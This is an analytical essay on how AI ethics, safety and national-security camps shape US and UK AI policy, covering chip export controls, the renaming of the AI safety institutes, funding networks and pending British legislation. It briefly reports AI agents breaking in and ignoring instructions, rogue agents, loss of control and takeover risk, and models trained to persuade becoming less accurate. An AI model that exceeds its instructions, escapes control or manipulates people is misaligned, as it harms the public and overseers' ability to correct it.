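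The remaining recommendations concern national security and industrial policy. Fist and colleagues want more spying on Chinese AI developers, tighter chip controls, faster permits for power lines, and a government facility to guard model weights. RAND estimates that a small trial version of such a facility would cost $37 million to $50 million.

The two camps could sign some of the claims in these two works, though probably not the same ones.

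| Claim | Source | Ethics camp | Safety camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a war over AI matters more than winning a race | RAND | Yes | Yes |
| Governments have little influence over the pace of AI | RAND | No | Mostly no |
| The United States should build defences against rivals' AI weapons | RAND | Doubtful | Some would |
| Companies should disclose how they manage risks, and the law should protect whistleblowers | Institute for Progress | Yes | Yes |
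| A single company could gain dangerous power from AI | Institute for Progress | Yes | Yes |
| Officials should plan now for slowing automated AI research | Institute for Progress | Some would | Yes |
| Intelligence agencies should collect more on Chinese AI companies | Institute for Progress | Doubtful | Some would |
| The country needs more data centres, with faster permits | Institute for Progress | Mostly no | Divided |

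The agreement on corporate power is weaker than it looks. None of the recommendations would limit the size of an AI company, and the only one on antitrust law would protect companies from it when they share information about attempts to copy their models. Fist and colleagues ask the government to write guidelines for managing rapid AI progress, and they name AI companies, chip makers and testing organisations such as METR and Apollo as groups to consult. The list isn't exhaustive, but it includes no civil rights group or trade union.

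### How export controls on chips work

Chip controls are the policy most closely associated with the security think tanks. They work in four steps:

1. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips are powerful enough to restrict.
2. A company that wants to sell such a chip to China must apply for a licence, which the government can refuse. The Trump administration extended this requirement in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of stock, according to Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*.
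3. Because China could otherwise make its own chips, the government also restricts the machines that manufacture them. It needs allies to do the same, since some of the most important machines are Dutch. China can still buy some of the machines that print chips with deep ultraviolet light.
4. Officials try to stop evasion. Smugglers can move chips through other countries, front companies can order them from manufacturers such as TSMC, and Chinese developers can rent them from data centres abroad.

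Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much. They attribute the difference to approved sales, smuggling, orders through front companies and chip rentals. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service.

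They credit the tenfold advantage with keeping American models about eight months ahead. They think tighter controls, protection against theft and a stop to Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models could at best extend the lead to over two years. That projection is less certain than the case for closing the gaps, because the tenfold figure comes from work they have not yet published and the estimated gain from stopping that training comes from American industry.

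Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the controls a failure. He also argues that America is better off if China depends on American chips than if it has none, and he persuaded President Trump to lift a ban in 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Both sides were arguing about how to stay ahead of China.

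### Why Nvidia spoke of "doomers"

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal, would require chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who introduced it, called it an "America First amendment". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that Americans could not use, Gizmodo reported. Nvidia called the bill "doomer science fiction", according to TMCnet.

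"Doomer" usually means someone who fears that AI could destroy humanity, and people who use the word often associate it with effective altruism. Neither Banks nor Carson argued that AI could cause human extinction. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a speaker who opposed selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China called the country America's "primary adversary" and the sales a disaster for national security. Someone could hold that view and still dismiss fears of extinction.

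But the label had some basis, because the coalition behind chip controls does include researchers who fear catastrophe. They support the controls for their own reason, which is that large training runs are easier to supervise when few people can carry them out. Hawks and safety researchers therefore have an incompletely theorized agreement, and Nvidia could attack the rule by naming the supporters the Trump administration liked least. David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser at the time, similarly said that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI (Fortune, 2025).

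Congress dropped the chip proposal from the annual defence bill in December 2025, soon after Huang met Trump, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. It is hard to tell whether the label mattered, since Huang also had a commercial argument and direct access to the president. But the episode shows that when groups support a policy for different reasons, an opponent can hold each of them responsible for the others' views.

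### From "safe and trustworthy" to "Super Intelligence"

The US government has also shifted its language from safety to security. Its AI Safety Institute began within NIST in November 2023. When the institute announced new leaders in April 2024, NIST's director spoke of AI that is "safe and trustworthy", according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, became head of AI safety, and Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, became a senior adviser. More than 200 organisations, including unions and nonprofits, joined a consortium to help with the institute's work.

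Serena Oduro of Data & Society thinks the narrowing had already begun by then. She writes in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) that NIST's plans at the institute's first workshop included a working group on society and technology. She asked for every group to consider bias and discrimination, but NIST did not take up the suggestion, and the society group became one on "Safety & Security". She says government work on AI has gone "from ethical to trustworthy to responsible to safe to secure".

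After Trump returned to office, NIST issued new instructions in 2025 that dropped terms about safety and fairness. According to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, Wired reported that NIST told staff to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" and encouraged "America First" work.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, and promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI's new tasks include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and looking for hidden weaknesses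 in foreign AI systems.

These tasks still covered much of what the safety camp wanted, and Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026. But CAISI had little influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI also played only a minor part when the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's own models, Mythos and Fable.

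By October the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred term for AI. That month The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office (AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

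Some critics worry that the White House could now alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others told AP that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In August, Fist and colleagues had asked for at least $84 million, a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and enough autonomy to advise the whole government. Of these, the center seems to have gained only the direct line so far.

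### Three ways to read the security group

Security researchers can be seen as a separate group, with its own subjects and training, or as members of the safety camp who use language that policymakers in Washington will listen to. Civil liberties advocates often argue that the researchers' affiliation matters less than what the language of national security leaves out.

Whether authorship supports treating these think tanks as a separate group depends on the institution. CSET's workshop report on automated research lists Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research among its authors. Saif Khan, who helped draft it, was a lead author of the Institute for Progress report seven months later. That report adapts a diagram by Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper on compute governance. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, recommended the report in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. These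 people appear to form one network that works on safety and security together.

RAND's strategists are further from the safety camp and sometimes argue with it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states should deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Their proposal used the language of nuclear deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined it for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr's later *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offered mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

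Funding is weaker evidence that these think tanks belong to the safety camp. Critics often point out that Coefficient Giving has paid for AI work at both CSET and RAND, and a co-founder of the Institute for Progress now works at Coefficient Giving. But RAND worked for the US military for decades before this money existed, and its rideout strategy rejects slowing AI down, which an organisation hired to argue for the safety camp would be unlikely to recommend.

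The recommendations are also mixed evidence for a separate group. A researcher who cared only about beating China would support chip controls and new data centres, but would have little reason to propose joint risk guidelines with Beijing, as Fist and colleagues do. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) presents risk management as part of national competitiveness. That could be a safety argument framed in terms of competition, or a defence analyst's ordinary belief that a country that keeps having accidents will lose. I think RAND's strategists look most like a separate group, while the Institute for Progress and CSET's work on automated research overlap heavily with the safety camp.

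The third reading is compatible with either of these. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, which overshadowed privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The history of CAISI largely supports him. The tests the government kept are for weapons and foreign threats, and the public can no longer read the results.

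The charge applies less well to the think tanks. Fist and colleagues want most disclosures to be public and verification tools to protect privacy. RAND's Cibralic (2026) argues in *The Strategist's Dilemma* that duties to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality should limit what a country may do for its own citizens. Oduro also says that NIST often addressed bias inadequately under Biden, before the turn to security.

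But some of the think tanks' own work has the same gap. RAND's Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to make polarised debates more productive in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. Fudan University's notice of the report (2026), which has the same title, describes a debate between people who want rapid progress and people who see AI as an existential threat, and leaves out those who worry about discrimination or surveillance.

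In a more practical example, the Institute for Progress report suggests that internet, cloud and financial companies pool data on their networks to track AI-driven attacks, perhaps with help from the National Security Agency. This could catch attackers that no single company would notice. It would also give an intelligence agency a role in a system built on ordinary customers' records, and the proposal sets no limits on what else the agency could do with them.

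## British institutes and the government's turn to frontier safety

The British government dropped "safety" from its AI institute's name in February 2025, four months before the US government did the same. By then, British policy researchers had been arguing for nearly two years about which harms the institute should study. Their field is small, and several of these researchers have worked for the institute.

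### Six institutes and their funders

| Organisation | What it works on | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, London | How data and AI affect people and society | Mainly the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust |
| Alan Turing Institute, London | Data science and AI, as the national research institute | Mainly government research funding |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, London | Government policy on extreme risks | Private philanthropy |
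| GovAI | Governance of advanced AI | Philanthropy, including large grants from Coefficient Giving |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Cambridge | Social, ethical and long-term effects of AI | A founding grant from the Leverhulme Trust |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | Dangers that could end or wreck civilisation | Private donors and research grants |

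The two Cambridge centres share staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to build up CSER, has also worked at CFI, and so has Jess Whittlestone. Stephen Cave was running CFI when he and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their 2019 comment against dividing near-term from long-term concerns. Cave also wrote with a CFI colleague, Kanta Dihal, about how films, stock photographs and voice assistants usually present AI as white. A researcher at Cambridge could therefore discuss racial stereotypes and human extinction with the same colleagues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method does not capture this overlap because it counts every CSER paper as safety research.

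### The taskforce and the summit

In March 2023 the Conservative government proposed to regulate AI without a new law or regulator. Ministers gave flexibility and innovation as their reasons, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own areas. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 of them have some responsibility for it.

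A month later the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had just published an essay in the Financial Times warning of a race towards "God-like AI". In September 2023 ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Frontier models now had a dedicated team, but someone refused a loan by an algorithm still had to work out which of the 13 regulators to complain to.

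Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Just before it opened, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and individuals sent him an open letter organised by the Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that it focused on frontier models and ignored harms people were already suffering, such as losing a job because of an algorithmic decision.

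The guest list partly weakens the complaint, since Ada, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League were all invited, as were GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The signatories had a stronger case about unions and community groups, and about the agenda, which invited groups could not change. The 28 countries and the EU that signed the summit's declaration agreed to concentrate on risks from frontier AI, though the declaration also mentions fairness, bias and privacy.

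Sunak used the summit to turn the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's founding plan was broader than the summit's agenda. Officials promised to evaluate effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Early in 2024 the institute published test results showing racial bias in an image generator.

### What the word "security" left out

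Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, announced the new name around the time of the Munich Security Conference. His department said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (2025). Days earlier, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned a summit in Paris against being too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune (2025) described Kyle as striking "a very similar note".

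In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected the institute's concern with serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse.

The government separated crime from ordinary lawful use rather than simply putting future harms ahead of present ones, since people already suffer from fraud and child abuse. The institute can study a gang that uses AI to cheat pensioners, but an employer who unknowingly buys a biased hiring tool is outside its focus. Loss of control remained within its focus, and the written statement in Parallel Parliament (2025) warns that dangers may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

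Hogarth, still the institute's chair, told reporters that its focus had been on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the founding plan and the tests on the image generator. Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He was probably right about the teams testing whether models could help with weapons.

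Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at Ada, was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute raised a different objection in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). It pointed to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and argued that frontier models have cyber weaknesses that could themselves threaten national security if armed forces rely on them. This security argument does not depend on concerns about algorithmic bias.

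### Pressure on the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute already had a programme on defence and national security when Kyle wrote to its chair in July 2025. He wanted defence at the centre of the institute's work, suggested it needed new leaders for this, and warned that the government might review its long-term funding.

The institute was reorganising. It had told about 50 staff that they might lose their jobs, and was closing projects on online safety, housing and health inequality. In August some of its staff complained to the Charity Commission about how the trustees were running the institute, and said they feared it would collapse if Kyle withdrew its funding. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced in September that she would leave, and the institute promised to do more work on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that Britain controls.

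Kyle got most of what he asked for without a new law, because his government supplied most of the money. But the reorganisation had started before his letter, so he did not cause every closure. Some staff had also lost confidence in their managers for reasons unrelated to defence.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's main income does not depend on ministers, which makes it easier for its staff to criticise them. It sometimes takes public money, however. *Evaluation of foundation models*, its study of how developers and institutes test models, states that a government research programme paid for the work and that the conclusions are not the government's.

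### Ada's study of model testing

For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), researchers reviewed the literature and spoke to 16 experts from model developers, testing companies, universities and civil society between January and April 2024. Because the sample was small and chosen by the institute, the interviews are better evidence of what problems exist than of how common they are.

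The researchers looked at the two usual methods of testing models. In benchmarking, testers give a model a standard set of questions and compare its score with other models' scores. In red teaming, people attack the model to find its flaws. A developer can cheat on a benchmark by training the model on the questions, which the researchers compare with seeing an exam paper beforehand. Red teams are expensive, and people with the right expertise are hard to recruit.

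Both methods also test a model in the laboratory, whereas people use it as part of a product. A company that builds on the model can remove its safety features with a small change, so a pass for one version may be little evidence that the next is safe. Ada's researchers concluded that testing was useful but could not establish that a model was safe. They wanted it combined with incident reporting, monitoring after release and tests designed for particular uses.

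Interviewees also reported that bad results did not always change what companies did. Testing was voluntary, and companies decided who got access and which tests to run. Ada therefore recommended new legal powers for regulators, including the power to block a release. It has also argued that the safety institute should have a legal right of access to models and should work as part of a wider system of regulators.

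This resembles the licences that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a year earlier for frontier models, although Ada's reasons include discrimination and over-reliance on chatbots as well as dangerous abilities. Ada was more cautious about the timing. Its researchers ranked three uses of testing by how workable they were at the time, with gathering evidence for policymakers first, investigating a particular model or company second, and compulsory tests before release last. They also wanted the public, especially people affected by AI systems, to help design the tests, an idea the 2023 proposal did not emphasise.

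Two years later the institute still had no legal powers and developers still dealt with it voluntarily, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes. One argument for keeping it that way is that companies may share more with scientists who cannot punish them. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the institute as carefully balancing its contact with developers against calls for regulation.

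### From civil society to the institute, and out again

Andrew Strait was an associate director at Ada before he joined AISI, where he has led work on how society can cope with advanced AI. Jade Leung helped run GovAI and worked on governance at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI at the time of Bletchley and is now one of AISI's two directors under a Labour government.

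These careers meet the earlier test of acceptance, at least in one direction, because AISI hired one person from Ada and one from GovAI into senior jobs. But three well-known cases are not enough to show how often staff cross over. Strait's new post was also on social effects, so his move could equally reflect a division of labour inside AISI.

Others have left for nonprofits. Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. In 2019 he and Amanda Askell published a paper arguing that AI safety needed social scientists, because training a model on human judgements requires knowing how people make them. In 2026 Irving founded Resolution, first called Sequent, with other researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment.

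Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the group needs. Coefficient Giving is initially the only funder, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical work on alignment, or else to find out why alignment is hard. Its founders believe superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

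The money is large compared with what the same people had to give away in government. According to Resolution, AISI's alignment team ran the £30 million Alignment Project, which offered outside researchers up to £1 million each. The AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* states that AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The state trained and paid a team that a private donor can now support on a bigger scale, and the government will find it hard to match the offer if it wants to keep such people. Britain may still benefit from the research if Resolution publishes it, but ministers will no longer decide what the team studies.

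### Persuasion research at a security institute

AISI continued to study AI's effects on society after it changed its name. In 2025 its researchers and colleagues at Oxford and other universities reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 AI models. Further training a model to be persuasive increased its effect on people's opinions much more than tailoring its messages to each person did. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

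Hackenburg and colleagues, again working with Oxford, followed up in June 2026 with the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI systems beat champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than reported opinions, because people in an experiment can easily say they have changed their minds. Still, volunteers agree to have the conversation, and outside an experiment most people can close the chat window.

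Researchers in the ethics camp have long worried about companies and campaigns that manipulate people. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation among its four compulsory risks, so the safety side treats it as serious too. AISI can present persuasion as a security subject because a hostile state or a fraudster could use a persuasive model. Its published research also covers emotional dependence, which is harder to present as a matter of crime or national security. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that about a third of the British adults it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

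In practice, the turn to security was less sweeping than critics feared in February 2025, at least for subjects that can be described as a threat to the public. Bias fares worse, because a model that gives women poorer career advice harms many people slightly, with no attacker or dramatic incident. Ministers had also named bias as a subject to avoid.

### The bill that has not arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the planned bill had been delayed and would be narrow. The witness quoted the government's description of its scope, "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. The bill therefore continued the focus on frontier models that began with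 the taskforce.

Others in Parliament wanted broader legislation. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes, who had introduced his own AI bill in 2023, later called for a law based on principles that would apply in every sector (Holmes, 2026). He quoted Ada's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Another member introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Such private members' bills seldom become law without the government's help.

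The Joint Committee has twelve members from both Houses of Parliament, who belong to the three largest British parties of recent decades or to none. It published the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, after taking more than 70 written submissions and holding ten hearings. Most of the harms in it are ones the ethics camp studies:

- sexualised deepfakes of women and girls;
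- profiling of prisoners that falls hardest on Black and minority ethnic people;
- software that marks workers for discipline without good reason;
- face scanning in public without consent.

But the committee also took up the safety camp's concerns. It cited the July break-in by OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems can ignore instructions. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026), the practices it wants to prohibit include inferring people's emotions and developing very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The details would depend on a public consultation.

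Those prohibitions are a trade of the kind described earlier, with one clause for each group. The committee's proposals on responsibility better support the erosion claim. Existing British law mostly applies to whoever uses an AI system, such as an employer or a council, and developers can pass liability on to these users by contract. The committee wants a single regulator to enforce duties of due diligence on developers, who are better placed to prevent harm. These duties would require developers to check for both bias and dangerous abilities before release, so people from both camps could support them for different reasons.

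Some regulators were less convinced that Britain needs a new law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". At a hearing in February 2026, regulators warned that legal powers would achieve little without money and closer cooperation. A single AI regulator could improve cooperation but would also need funding.

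The committee made 20 recommendations, and the government had two months to answer (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, had inherited both the promise and the dispute.

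His AI minister tried to address both concerns in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He discussed both the ban on sexual images made without consent and the dangers of "super intelligence", and promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

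The measures his government announced that day were about security. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets rules for essential services, to deal with loss of control, and would look at how companies should report near misses. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked for a national system of AI incident reports in 2024. Later that month, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government proposed a clause giving itself wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That would be the compulsory access Ada wanted, but in a law about cyber security. Whether officials could use it to check for discrimination would depend on the final wording and how they interpreted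 it.

The government has also increased funding for frontier safety. The October budget added £120 million for AISI and £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

On 29 November AISI's directors warned Burnham that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. The next day Burnham announced that he would chair a cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact".

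The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check them, and AI should be a force for good. Hardly anyone in either camp would object, because the aims leave open which risks and incidents count. AISI is to publish the more detailed standards, so its focus on security will affect which ones do.

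Burnham also blamed AI tools for a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The department pays benefits and state pensions, so an attack on it can hurt the people the ethics camp worries about most. A stronger cyber law would protect those claimants from attackers, but not from wrongful refusals by the department's own software.

The government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The United States belongs to the G20, so British legislation depends partly on Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The G20 leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027. If ministers wait for that meeting, people with complaints about biased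 or intrusive AI will have to rely on existing law and the 13 regulators for at least another year.

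## How funding and employers get researchers labelled

When Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues left AISI to found Resolution, Coefficient Giving began paying them instead of the British government, but their subject stayed much the same. Sorting researchers by funder would move them to a different camp. People in Washington have sorted AI policy researchers this way since at least 2023, and in autumn 2026 the Trump administration used the same method against people who wanted to slow AI down.

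### How a grant becomes a label

People who label researchers by their funding reason that if a funder favours some conclusion, and a researcher at an institute it funds reaches that conclusion, then the researcher reached it because of the money and belongs to the funder's camp.

The last step doesn't follow from the other three. Money can affect research in at least three ways, two of which don't change the researcher's opinions.

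| What the funder does | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Picks people who already agree | Selection criteria that ask for shared concerns; grantees who held the view before the grant | Grantees who disagree with the funder in public |
| Sets the questions | Grants for named topics; an institute that drops other subjects once the money arrives | Money that the institute can spend on any subject |
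| Changes the answers | Drafts that shift after the funder comments; a contract that lets the funder block publication | Published findings that the funder disliked |

Suppose 100 researchers with safety grants study whether to license AI developers, and 80 recommend it. If 75 would have done so without a grant, the grants account for five of the 80 recommendations. If only 20 would have, the grants account for 60. An outsider can't tell these cases apart without knowing what the same researchers wrote before their grants, or what similar researchers concluded without one.

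A funder can still distort policy by picking researchers who already agree with it. If it pays for the 75 and nobody pays for those who disagree, officials will hear the case for licences far more often than the case against them, even if every researcher is sincere.

A legislator's aide with an hour to spare can't check every argument, so the aide can reasonably be more careful with advice whose funder wanted a particular answer, though none of this settles whether licences are a good idea.

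### Horizon's fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Senator Martin Heinrich had a fellow, as did the two Republican senators working with him on AI legislation and Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

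Raji told Politico that the network's focus on speculative dangers would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies, and that licences would entrench the largest companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who worked on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that Congress would deal with AI only once and would focus on the wrong risks. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to fellows working on any issue in which their funder has an interest.

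Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Heinrich's office said his fellow worked under senior aides, and another senator's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology.

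The best evidence against Horizon was about how it selected fellows. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 invited candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. By the time Politico looked, the wording about shared interests was no longer on Horizon's website. This supports the idea that the programme at first attracted people already worried about catastrophe, but it is not evidence that anyone told a fellow what to write.

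Lazzaro (2023) retold the story in stronger terms in Fortune, describing Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Politico had found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website. But the critics had a point about visibility. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon hid the link to the original donor. A lobbyist or campaigner who met a fellow in a senator's office would probably not have known who paid the fellow's salary.

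Critics also suspected a commercial motive, since Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and licences might protect the company from competitors. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic had already opposed licences in June 2023 because they looked like "picking winners", which counts against the theory that the network wanted them for Anthropic's benefit.

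### RAND and the Biden order

Politico's other target was RAND. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $15.5 million, with $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy chose these subjects, but RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could choose the projects. Matheny had worked in Biden's White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic.

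In the month of the first grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI to several policy groups and said about 40 congressional staff had seen it. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't final.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. A Politico newsletter, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), added that some RAND employees feared the think tank had become a vehicle for effective altruist ideas. RAND replied that it researches important topics and shares the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). A RAND spokesperson had earlier told Politico that strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

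Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised this in a letter to Matheny in September 2024. He cited Politico's finding that RAND had supplied "substantial" drafts for the part of the order that required companies to report on powerful models. He also noted that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. RAND had described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

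RAND's help with the order is well documented, and so are the grants. The claim that the grants explain the help is an inference, and Matheny's history suggests that his views came first. In 2017, six years before the grants, he told an effective altruism conference that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" for members of the movement. According to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, an unnamed former defence official treated the speech as the start of a plan to place people who shared Matheny's "AI-doomerism worldview". RAND rejected the label and said that existential threat is "not the lens" through which it approaches AI. It has also denied that Matheny had any role in writing the order.

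The speech is better evidence than the grants because it is Matheny's own account of what he wanted. It supports the first mechanism in the table, in which a funder backs people who already agree with it. Evidence for the third mechanism would have to come from drafts or correspondence with the donor, and neither Politico nor Cruz produced any.

A funder's share of an institute's income can also matter. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy in two grants, and Politico reported that nearly all its money came from that funder. CSET says it has "complete and independent discretion" over its research, and that some of its researchers have emphasised AI's real-world harms as well as its long-term risks. But a think tank that gets most of its money from one donor has more to lose from a quarrel with that donor than RAND does.

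### Paul Christiano at NIST

Researchers can also be labelled without receiving a grant. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some employees of the standards agency NIST were threatening to resign because they expected Paul Christiano to join its new AI Safety Institute. The employees, whom it did not name, feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the agency's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him a month later.

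The government was going to pay Christiano, so the objection concerned his associates and beliefs. He had said publicly that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died. An employee could reasonably ask whether someone with that view would neglect other harms, but the answer depended on what he did in the job, which he had not yet started.

### The older charge against AI ethics

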